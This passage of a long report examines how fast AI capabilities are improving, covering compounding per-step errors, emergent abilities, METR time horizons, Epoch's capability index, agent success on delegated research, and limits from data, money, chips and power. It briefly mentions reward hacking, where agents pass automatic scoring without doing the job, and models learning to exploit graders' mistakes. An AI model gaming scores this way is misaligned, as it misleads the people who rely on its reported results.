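| 0.95 | 8% | 13.5 |
| 0.99 | 61% | 69 |
| 0.999 | 95% | 693 |

When errors are rare, the number of steps a model has a 50% chance of completing without a mistake is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore makes feasible tasks about ten times as long. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% does this, but it would look like stagnation on a test of single steps, which is why *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) warns against judging progress by short tasks.

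By the same formula, raising the success rate on a long task from 10% to 90% requires cutting the error rate per step about twentyfold, whatever the number of steps. That could take several generations of models if each one halves the errors. The improvement looks sudden when plotted against accuracy per step, but an observer who tracks the error rate can see it coming.

If an agent has to be more reliable, the tasks it can handle are much shorter. An agent that completes a 69-step task half the time can complete only 22 steps with 80% reliability, and only one step with 99%.

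### When errors are not independent

The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to fail and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that errors are not independent even across the digits of a sum.

Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn. At a constant 99% accuracy, a model would get through 69 turns without an error half the time, but even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns.

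Part of the decline came from the conversation getting longer. To look for another cause, the team planted wrong totals in the model's earlier answers, and found that the more errors those answers contained, the more new ones the model made. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning models largely avoided it. In the team's 2025 tests, GPT-5 with reasoning could carry out over 2,100 steps in one turn, while DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning failed at four.

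Real tasks also vary in difficulty, which makes the pattern of errors hard to infer from results. Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a task would take a person. He later concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on. Ruiqi Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the usual data cannot support that conclusion, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve. Suppose an agent gets 90% of steps right on half of all tasks and 99.9% on the other half. Its overall success rate is 67% on ten-step tasks, 48% on fifty-step tasks and 45% on hundred-step tasks. The risk of failing at each step appears to decline as a task goes on, even though it is constant within every task.

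Ruiqi Zhao also ran four experiments in which two open reasoning models did the same first steps in a short task and in one twice as long. The models were less accurate on those steps in the longer task. Where this happens, p^k overestimates success on long tasks if p is measured on short ones. It underestimates success where an agent can notice and correct its mistakes, for instance by running a program's tests.

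### Jumps that survive better scoring

Model size is a poor guide to ability, since Chinchilla outperformed the larger Gopher. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) therefore examined how ability varies with loss. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 tests. As in the experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, models with equal loss did about equally well.

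On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, two exams and two sets of mathematical word problems, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. For the exams, the threshold remained when the team measured the probability that a model gave to the right option, which is good evidence that the scoring method alone did not create it. However, the threshold marks the start of a gradual improvement, and its value would differ for other training data.

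Chance in training can also turn gradual progress into a jump. Researchers usually train only one model of each size, because training is expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting parameters and the order of the examples. The researchers trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that managed the longer sums and one that mostly failed.

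As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose fairly gradually, but the most common outcome switched from failure to success. A researcher who did only one run at each size could see either gradual improvement or a sudden jump, depending on luck. The split between successful and failed runs persisted under a continuous measure of error, so scoring by exact match had not caused it. Models with a single layer never learned the longer sums, however wide they were, so the task also required a minimum capacity.

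Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined what changes inside a model when an ability appears suddenly. They used versions of the small, open Pythia models saved during training, with ten random seeds for each size. In one test, the model had to continue a sequence it had seen once before. The probability it gave to the right token stayed very low, then jumped between one saved version and the next. The timing of the jump varied from run to run, but larger models tended to learn the skill earlier.

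The leap coincided with a change in the model's attention, the mechanism that selects which earlier tokens the model uses. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns into the version from just before the leap, they recovered most of the ability. This is stronger evidence of a real change than any test score, though the largest of these models had only 410 million parameters.

Smooth scaling laws are compatible with these findings. A model that learns thousands of small skills, each one abruptly and at a different time, can still have an average loss that falls smoothly. Averaging over many models also smooths out sudden changes in individual ones. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 analysis in which Sun and Wang examined two sets of public models, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569, and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks, though individual models may still have acquired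 particular skills suddenly.

### Jumps in the history of technology

In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020), AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looks at how often other technologies have advanced suddenly. It measures each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. If a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, a new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

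The group examined 38 trends and found ten events that clearly put at least one trend more than a century ahead of its earlier rate of progress. Twelve of the trends had such a jump. The researchers had chosen trends that seemed likely to contain one, so these jumps are probably less common among trends in general. Neither of the two AI trends, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, had a jump of ten years or more.

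*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains how gradual progress produced one of the ten jumps. Aeroplanes had been improving in speed and range since 1903, but they could not break the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. In 1919 one made the crossing at around four times the speed of the fastest liner. Intercontinental missiles later caused a similar jump, which Grace thinks people could have forecast by tracking the range and speed of rockets.

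AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* calls the question open but finds none of the arguments for a large jump convincing. One argument is that developers could run a huge number of copies of an AGI as soon as they had built one. AI Impacts replies that this is true of all software, and that the copies would replace slightly worse programs that were already widespread.

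Another argument for sudden arrival is that a small technical gain may cross a threshold of usefulness, as when a boat becomes just good enough to reach the next island. The group answers that if people expect a large reward beyond a threshold, they will spend heavily to reach it early, and the extra cost will offset much of the gain. For example, nuclear weapons delivered about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate in energy per unit of weight, but they were not clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion. This reply works best when developers know where the threshold is, so it is weaker for an ability that appears as a by-product of general training.

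The case also rests on an estimate that large jumps are extremely rare, made when the group had verified only about five. Grace later wrote that they were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. Because the method compares each advance with the previous trend, very fast but steady progress counts as continuous, even if society has little time to adjust.

### What would count as a threshold

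Researchers who claim that a model has crossed a capability threshold should be able to show that the jump persists when they give partial credit, use enough test questions and compare closely spaced model sizes. They also need several training runs to distinguish a change in what models can learn from a lucky random seed. Finding a new internal mechanism is the best evidence, if inserting it produces the ability and disabling it removes the ability. Berti and colleagues note that most of the 137 emergent abilities listed by Wei and colleagues have never been tested this way.

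A jump can matter to users even if it fails all these tests. A customer who needs a working program or a correct tax return gets little from one that is nearly right, so the all-or-nothing scoring that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised is often the right measure of usefulness. If a firm will hand over a 50-step job only to an agent that completes such jobs 95% of the time, the agent must get 99.9% of steps right. An agent that gets 99% of steps right fails about two jobs in five, so the firm still has to check every job.

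An average score can also hide a sudden change in one ability. If a model goes from always failing one task to always completing it, its average on a benchmark of a hundred tasks rises by one point. Someone who follows only the average will see another small improvement, even though a company that depends on that task can now automate it.

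## How fast are capabilities improving, on tests and in real work?

The length of software tasks that leading AI agents can complete, the best-known measure of AI progress, is growing about tenfold a year. People like this measure because it is in hours of human work, which mean more to an employer than an average benchmark score. But it is based on self-contained tasks that a computer can score. Internal figures from OpenAI and Google suggest that in everyday research, agents are reliable only on much shorter tasks.

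### How METR measures task length

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests what AI agents can do on their own. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced its best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Length seemed sensible to measure because, as METR's post of the same title (2025) explains, agents often have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out any single one. The time experts needed for a task also strongly predicted whether a model would succeed.

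To find the human times, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that takes one person one hour and another person four hours counts as a two-hour task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that people typically make about four attempts at each task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's figure.

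METR then gives each task to an agent six times, with tools and a limit on time and tokens, and an automatic scorer marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Reviewers check for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score without doing the job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the last step, which is to fit a logistic curve for each model:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

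- p is the model's chance of completing a task.
- t is the time a person needs for it.
- α is higher for more capable models.
- β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours, and each doubling of task length halves its odds of success (which makes β about 0.69). Its results would look like this:

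| Time a person needs | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 73 seconds | 99 to 1 | 99% |
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

METR publishes horizons at 50% and 80% reliability. For this model, they would be two hours at 50% and half an hour at 80%. To measure the 99% horizon, METR would need many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could spoil the estimate.

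An agent's two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. Their success rates also vary between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who gives it the same kind of job every day may therefore find that it nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

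The human times also come from people who are new to the task. Most real work draws on earlier conversations and familiarity with a company's code, which METR's contractors and the agents both lack. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time. A long task also has to be a single connected piece of work, so METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

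### From a seven-month doubling to less than four

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it estimated that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. METR also noted that the pace might have risen in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, but only six data points supported this. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, raising the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on that update, puts the new estimate of growth at about tenfold a year.

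In two years, a one-hour horizon would grow to about 11 hours if it doubled every seven months, and to 100 hours if it grew tenfold each year.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, writes that by early March she thought the forecast she had made in January 2026 was much too conservative. In January, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. METR then estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

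The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, however, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That range allows for anything from almost no progress since Opus 4.5 to a thirteenfold gain. The model could already do most of METR's tasks, so few were left to test its limits. METR has since warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended the measure with tasks that take people far longer. It estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, again roughly tenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons* had predicted that the pace would fall back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of developers' compute, but the pace had not fallen back by November.

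The update also included more open-ended tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The tenfold figure describes one kind of work, and these results are a reason not to extend it to other kinds.

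### A broader index

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Epoch AI publishes a more general measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. Epoch calculates the scores using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the test-takers at the same time. It uses this method because most models have been tested on only some of the benchmarks, and a simple average would favor models tested only on easy ones.

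In the version of the method that Epoch has published for its mathematics index, a model's chance of answering a question correctly is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If *a* is 1, a model two units above the difficulty succeeds 88% of the time, and a model two units below it 12%. Because many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, the method can compare two models that have no test in common.

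The ECI scale has arbitrary units. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but any other two numbers would have fitted the data equally well. A gain of 20 points is as large as the gain between those two models, which came out about 14 months apart, but it doesn't correspond to any number of hours or jobs. Nguyen and Fithian point out that Epoch can combine many benchmarks because it doesn't tie the score to an outside quantity such as human time, and that this makes the index harder to interpret.

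Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code to solve unusual problems.

Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, which represents constant progress. Another was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and a third was a line that could bend once, at whatever date fitted best. The other five curved upwards, from a very slight logarithmic acceleration through a quadratic, a power law and an exponential to a hyperbola. The hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date, so it represents what some people call a singularity.

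A flexible curve can match the past closely and still predict badly, so Epoch judged the curves on later data. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far off the curve's predictions were over the next six months. It then added the next model and repeated both steps. Epoch also tried several ways of choosing which models to include, partly because companies now release models more often, which can look like faster progress, and the main conclusions stayed the same.

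Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted them best overall, and reasoning models started from a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast. Several of the upward curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the study is good evidence of a speed-up but cannot show whether it will continue. The study also cannot isolate the cause, because developers began to use more reinforcement learning, more compute at the time of answering and written-out reasoning within the same few months.

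WeirdML results showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. On this benchmark, models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers had not trained their models for such restricted conditions. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change in the trend.

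The evidence since April shows the same trend as the other three measures. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities at Anthropic advancing roughly twice as fast as before.

### How much the numbers depend on the method

METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, though it is often based on a few attempts or a guess. METR also leaves out failed human attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with these uncertainties included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

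The horizons themselves were much less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the differences between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 12 hours could then be anywhere from 5 to 28 hours. Such an error would not change the growth rate, because it would multiply every horizon by the same factor. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 equals only about four months of progress.

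An error that grows with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks. If METR did, it has underestimated how long the long tasks take, so recent models have longer horizons than it reports and the true doubling time is shorter.

Nguyen and Fithian examined a different assumption, that tasks become harder for AI by the same amount each time the human time doubles. They reanalysed the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks and estimated the relationship from the data. Difficulty rose by nearly the same amount with each doubling over most of the range, but hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that can handle three-minute tasks is therefore close to handling 30-minute ones. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is also a tenfold increase, but it takes a much larger improvement.

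Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than the standard method did, on all 12 of the scores they calculated. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era models, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The methods nearly agree for the strongest models, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. Their result matters more for forecasts, because the straight line is not guaranteed to continue for tasks lasting weeks. The step from 30 hours to 300 could be much easier or much harder than the step from three hours to 30.

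They also estimated each model's ability directly from the tasks it solved, without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of general ability at software tasks than of the length of tasks models can complete.

This result also makes the word "exponential" less informative, because the horizon grows exponentially when plotted in hours, but nearly the same results form a straight line when plotted as ability. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that nobody can say which picture is right, because capability has no natural scale. One degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature wherever it starts, whereas one point on a benchmark might be a trivial gain or an enormous one. For instance, an AI that occasionally made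 scientific breakthroughs would already transform the world, and making them more often would add comparatively little. On this view, scores can show that one model is better than another, but not how many times better.

Lewis is right that claims about the shape of progress depend on the units. This weakens Epoch's conclusion too, since stretching the top of a scale turns a straight line into an accelerating one. But some comparisons hold on any scale that keeps models in the same order. If reasoning models take half as long as earlier models to get from one score to another, they are improving faster over that range. And an employer who wants to know how much work agents can take over can use the share of tasks the agents finish, without a scale of capability.

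### Delegated research at OpenAI and Google

METR does not claim that its time horizons measure all work. In other fields it found similar exponential trends but very different horizon lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several powers of ten. In its original study, agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, their performance was substantially lower when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. Task length is also a poor guide to difficulty in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite studies in which the time a task takes humans barely predicted AI success at understanding videos, or across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

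People tend to leave out these limits when they share the chart. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how often researchers, engineers and businesspeople have posted it, usually to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provided better evidence about real work by reporting on research tasks that employees had delegated to agents. Without human help, agents finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied greatly by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. Computing costs for some researchers' coding agents reached $23,000 a day.

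The success rate doubled within a year, which is fast progress. The odds of success rose nearly threefold, from about 0.30 to 0.85. If each doubling of task length halved the odds, as in the earlier example, this would be equivalent to a horizon that doubles about every five months. The calculation is rough, because real tasks may not follow that curve, but it gives no reason to think that progress in practical work has stalled. Still, a success rate of 46% on jobs that take half a day or less is far below what many people would expect from METR's chart.

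In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses this gap to attack AI forecasts more broadly. He uses ECI scores to estimate each model's METR horizon, here the length of task it can complete with 80% reliability, then compares the estimates with data from OpenAI and Google. The estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. The forecasts in AI 2027, an influential 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, are more than 110 times as long as either.

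The gap is even larger for the best models. For September 1, Naam's conversion from the ECI gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times his estimate for Google. This implies that agents could reliably do research tasks of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He also finds that the 80% horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

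One objection that Naam's article answers is that some of the tasks in the company data may be impossible. An employee might ask for a result that the data cannot support, or give the agent a job without the access it needs. Benchmark tasks have usually been checked for this. Impossible tasks lower the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. The model in the earlier table has horizons of two hours at 50% and 30 minutes at 80%. If 15% of its tasks at every length were impossible, it would have to complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% of all tasks, and its 80% horizon would fall to seven and a half minutes. Its 50% horizon would fall only to 84 minutes. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent could do no better than 80%.

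Another objection is that part of the gap may come from converting ECI scores into hours. Naam's figure of 26.7 hours is such a conversion, not a measurement, and it is well above the 16 hours at which METR considers its own readings unreliable. Anthropic may also be ahead of both companies, but it has not published comparable data, and Naam criticises it for this.

The comparison is further complicated because employees choose which tasks to delegate. As agents improve, employees are likely to hand over harder jobs of the same length, and the success rate would then rise more slowly than the agents' ability. Selection can also have the opposite effect if employees keep back the jobs they expect an agent to fail. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones, which it describes as easier and more verifiable. Newsroom America notes that people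 disagree about how to interpret the difference.

These objections make 133 a poor estimate of how far agents lag behind the forecasts, since a small share of impossible tasks could account for much of that ratio. They weaken Naam's general point less. An agent that really had an 80% horizon of more than a day would complete over 80% of tasks that take two to four hours. OpenAI's agents completed 46%. Impossible tasks alone could explain that difference only if they made up more than two in five of the jobs that OpenAI's staff delegated. More likely, ordinary research is harder for agents than METR's tasks of the same length, and forecasters who read the chart as a schedule for automating jobs expect too much too soon.

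### Why verifiable tasks improve fastest

Much of the gap between tests and real work comes from how developers train models. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the result, because it needs many graded attempts. If a check takes a minute, one machine can grade about 500,000 attempts a year. But a laboratory that has to wait six months to find out whether a new research direction was worth pursuing gets only two results a year, and when a direction fails, it may be unclear whether the idea or the execution was at fault.

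Automatic checks also help after training, because an agent can use them to correct its work or choose among several attempts. An agent that has written a research plan has no such check to run. It can reread the plan, but it will probably miss the same problems again.

The tasks that are easiest to train on are also the easiest to put into a benchmark, because training and benchmarking both need an easy way to score results. As a result, the best-known measures of progress come disproportionately from the areas where progress is fastest. Epoch AI says the three measures that accelerated in its study are concentrated in programming and mathematics, and that harder-to-check work may not have sped up in the same way. METR (2026) likewise limited its main finding about Claude Mythos 5.2 to verifiable tasks, on which it called the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1. It based this judgment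 mainly on the model's performance in an exercise on training a small language model quickly and on information that Anthropic provided.

But being easy to check is not enough for progress to accelerate. WeirdML is scored automatically, and progress there did not accelerate. Developers also have to train models on similar problems under similar conditions. OpenAI's complex inference coding doesn't fit easily either, since agents are supposed to be strongest at code. Tests measure only part of what makes such code good, because a large system may have faults that appear only under heavy use, and an engineer may need to know why colleagues built it in a particular way.

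Models are improving at judgment too. Although METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, they rated the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them. But METR's Matt Putz expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish. An expert has to read and assess every answer, so researchers can collect far fewer results than they can for programs, and they cannot convert a rating of "borderline" into a number of hours.

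## What could slow or stop the gains?

Developers have kept improving AI partly by multiplying its inputs. Our World in Data, drawing on Epoch AI's database of models, finds that the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimate, at about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, roughly 1,600 times Chinchilla's total. That growth can't go on forever, because text, money, chips and electricity are all limited. When one of them runs short, the effect on progress will depend on whether developers can substitute something else, and at what cost.

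### Training data

Hoffmann and colleagues proposed that the amount of training text should grow with the square root of compute. If compute grows 4.3-fold a year, the largest training run would need about twice as much text each year as the year before, and people do not write new text nearly that fast.

A shortage of human-written training text appears close. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run with Astra's compute would need 56 trillion tokens. At 500 tokens per parameter, the low end of the range Microsoft AI uses, it would need 280 trillion. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated the stock of usable public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The comparison is only illustrative, since part of a modern model's compute goes to reinforcement learning, which needs no new human text.

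A shortage of text makes extra compute less useful, but it does not stop training. In the corrected version of Hoffmann's formula, a model with 700 billion parameters trained on 14 trillion tokens has a reducible loss of 0.069, of which 0.032 comes from limited text. With the same amount of text, even an infinitely large model could not reduce that loss below 0.032.

Developers can train on the same text several times, though the model learns less from each repetition. They can also license private archives, transcribe video, or have models write synthetic training text. Synthetic text works best where a program can filter out the mistakes, which the next model would otherwise learn. Producing it takes compute, and it helps more in mathematics and programming than in subjects where checking the text takes a lot of work.

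### Money

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that annual global spending on AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion in 2026. That is almost 1% of gross world product, and it takes up most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies leading the construction.

The leading laboratories' compute has so far grown faster than the industry's. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15% to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. If both companies' compute grows fourfold a year and the world's total keeps tripling, a combined share of 20% will become 40% after about two and a half years and 80% after five.

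After that, they can grow only about as fast as the total. To sustain fourfold growth, the world would have to more than double its spending every year, even after allowing for cheaper chips. Even doubling it every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would mean spending $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI began to accelerate the whole economy dramatically.

Spending on compute shows little sign of slowing yet. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Rapidly growing revenue has helped to pay for this, but Anthropic also depends on its competitors for data-centre capacity. It agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year in rent, almost as much as OpenAI spent on compute in 2025.

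Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a "wall" if spending on AI stops growing. Constant spending would still add chips every year, the chips would still improve, and companies could keep training new models with the compute they had. Progress would probably be slower, though, because growth in compute has been one of its main causes.

### Chips

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Some of the data suggest that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant, and it may be a lull before sales of Nvidia's new Rubin chips show up in the figures.

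*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, because the number of chips and the performance per chip each grew about 1.6-fold a year. Either kind of growth can slow. According to Epoch AI, the bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor, rather than the processors themselves. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that almost all of the computing power behind AI models comes from chips made by one foundry in Taiwan. A war or an earthquake there could therefore set AI back much more abruptly than a gradual shortage would.

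Manufacturers have worked around part of the problem by designing chips for running models. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run agents grew nearly twice as much as raw computing power, which grew 2.6-fold. Running an agent also depends on how fast chips move data, and newer chips move it much faster.

Demand for AI may be growing faster than computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that, at a fixed model size and price, the number of tokens people want grows about tenfold a year, while capacity grows 3.4-fold. The demand figure comes from rough proxies, such as the number of tokens Google processes, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

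Companies have already begun to ration compute. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that Anthropic made subscribers use up their limits faster at peak hours, and that OpenAI began to close its video generator, Sora, while use of its coding assistant surged. Epoch AI expects the best models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) calculates that a given level of performance gets about 13 times cheaper each year, so those users may not lose much.

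### Electricity

Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that AI data centres had a power capacity of 29.6 gigawatts, about as much as New York State uses at peak demand. Most of that capacity serves many companies and users, so a single training run needs far less.

A training run the size of Astra's would occupy the equivalent of 270,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 100 days, if the chips averaged 40% of their peak of about 10^15 operations a second. OpenAI's data centres had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents and 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025. At the same power per chip, the run would draw about 0.3 gigawatts.

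One large site could supply that much power. But OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year and its power capacity threefold, so more efficient chips have offset only part of the growth. If the compute used in the largest training run keeps growing 4.3-fold a year and efficiency improves at OpenAI's past rate, a run of the same length would need about 1 gigawatt in 2027, 3 in 2028 and 10 in 2029. An older Epoch AI study, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, mentions plans for campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts.

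When power is limited, developers can train for longer, which spreads the same energy over more months, or split a run across several sites, which makes the run harder to coordinate. They can also generate their own electricity, often from gas, which raises emissions. Large sites are still expensive. Epoch AI estimates that a 1.1-gigawatt data centre in Indiana costs $35 billion.

Local opposition may come to limit AI progress more than generating capacity does. In November 2026, US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Constantin (2026, *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*).

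### Tasks with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning has reduced developers' dependence on human text, but it needs a supply of tasks that a computer can grade. The tasks also have to be of the right difficulty, because the algorithm reinforces a model's better attempts and can't do so when every attempt gets the same score. If the model's chance of success is p, the variance in its pass-or-fail scores is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time, about 0.01 when it succeeds 99% of the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails.

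As a model improves, its old tasks stop being useful, and developers have to find harder ones. Tasks that are much too hard don't help either. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 16 attempts produce at least one success only 15% of the time.

Developers do not publish inventories of their training tasks, so the evidence of a shortage is indirect. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test in which six models attempted tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. One organisation's tasks may not be typical, but the result fits the pattern in OpenAI's research data.

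Developers can get more training tasks by putting problems into a form a computer can check, as mathematicians do when they write proofs in Lean, a programming language for proofs. They can also build simulated workplaces. For work that suits neither method, they can pay experts to write marking criteria and have a second model apply them. But the experts are expensive, and the model in training may learn to exploit the grader's mistakes instead of doing better work.

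### The 2026 AI100 report

The most prominent recent statement that scaling is running into limits came from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project in which a panel of experts assesses the field every five years. Its third report, by a 12-person panel chaired by Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, appeared on November 10, 2026.

The panel credits scaling with the main advances in generative AI since 2021. But, as Constantin reports, it finds that developers are running short of new, high-quality data and that compute for leading models costs too much. It also says that "AI is not yet paying its way." The panel expects the next phase to rely on better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning.

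Epoch AI's figures support the panel's account of pressure on compute, but they show growth slowing rather than stopping. Having models reason for longer won't remove the need for chips, because it moves much of the computation from training to use, where demand is already straining supply.

AI could keep improving even if annual investment stopped growing, because scaling is not the only source of progress. On figures from Genewein and colleagues, cheaper computing (1.5-fold a year) and better algorithms (3-fold) would together still increase effective compute 4.5-fold a year. A hundredfold increase would then take about three years instead of two. The delay could be longer in practice, since some algorithmic gains depend on having more compute to test and use them.

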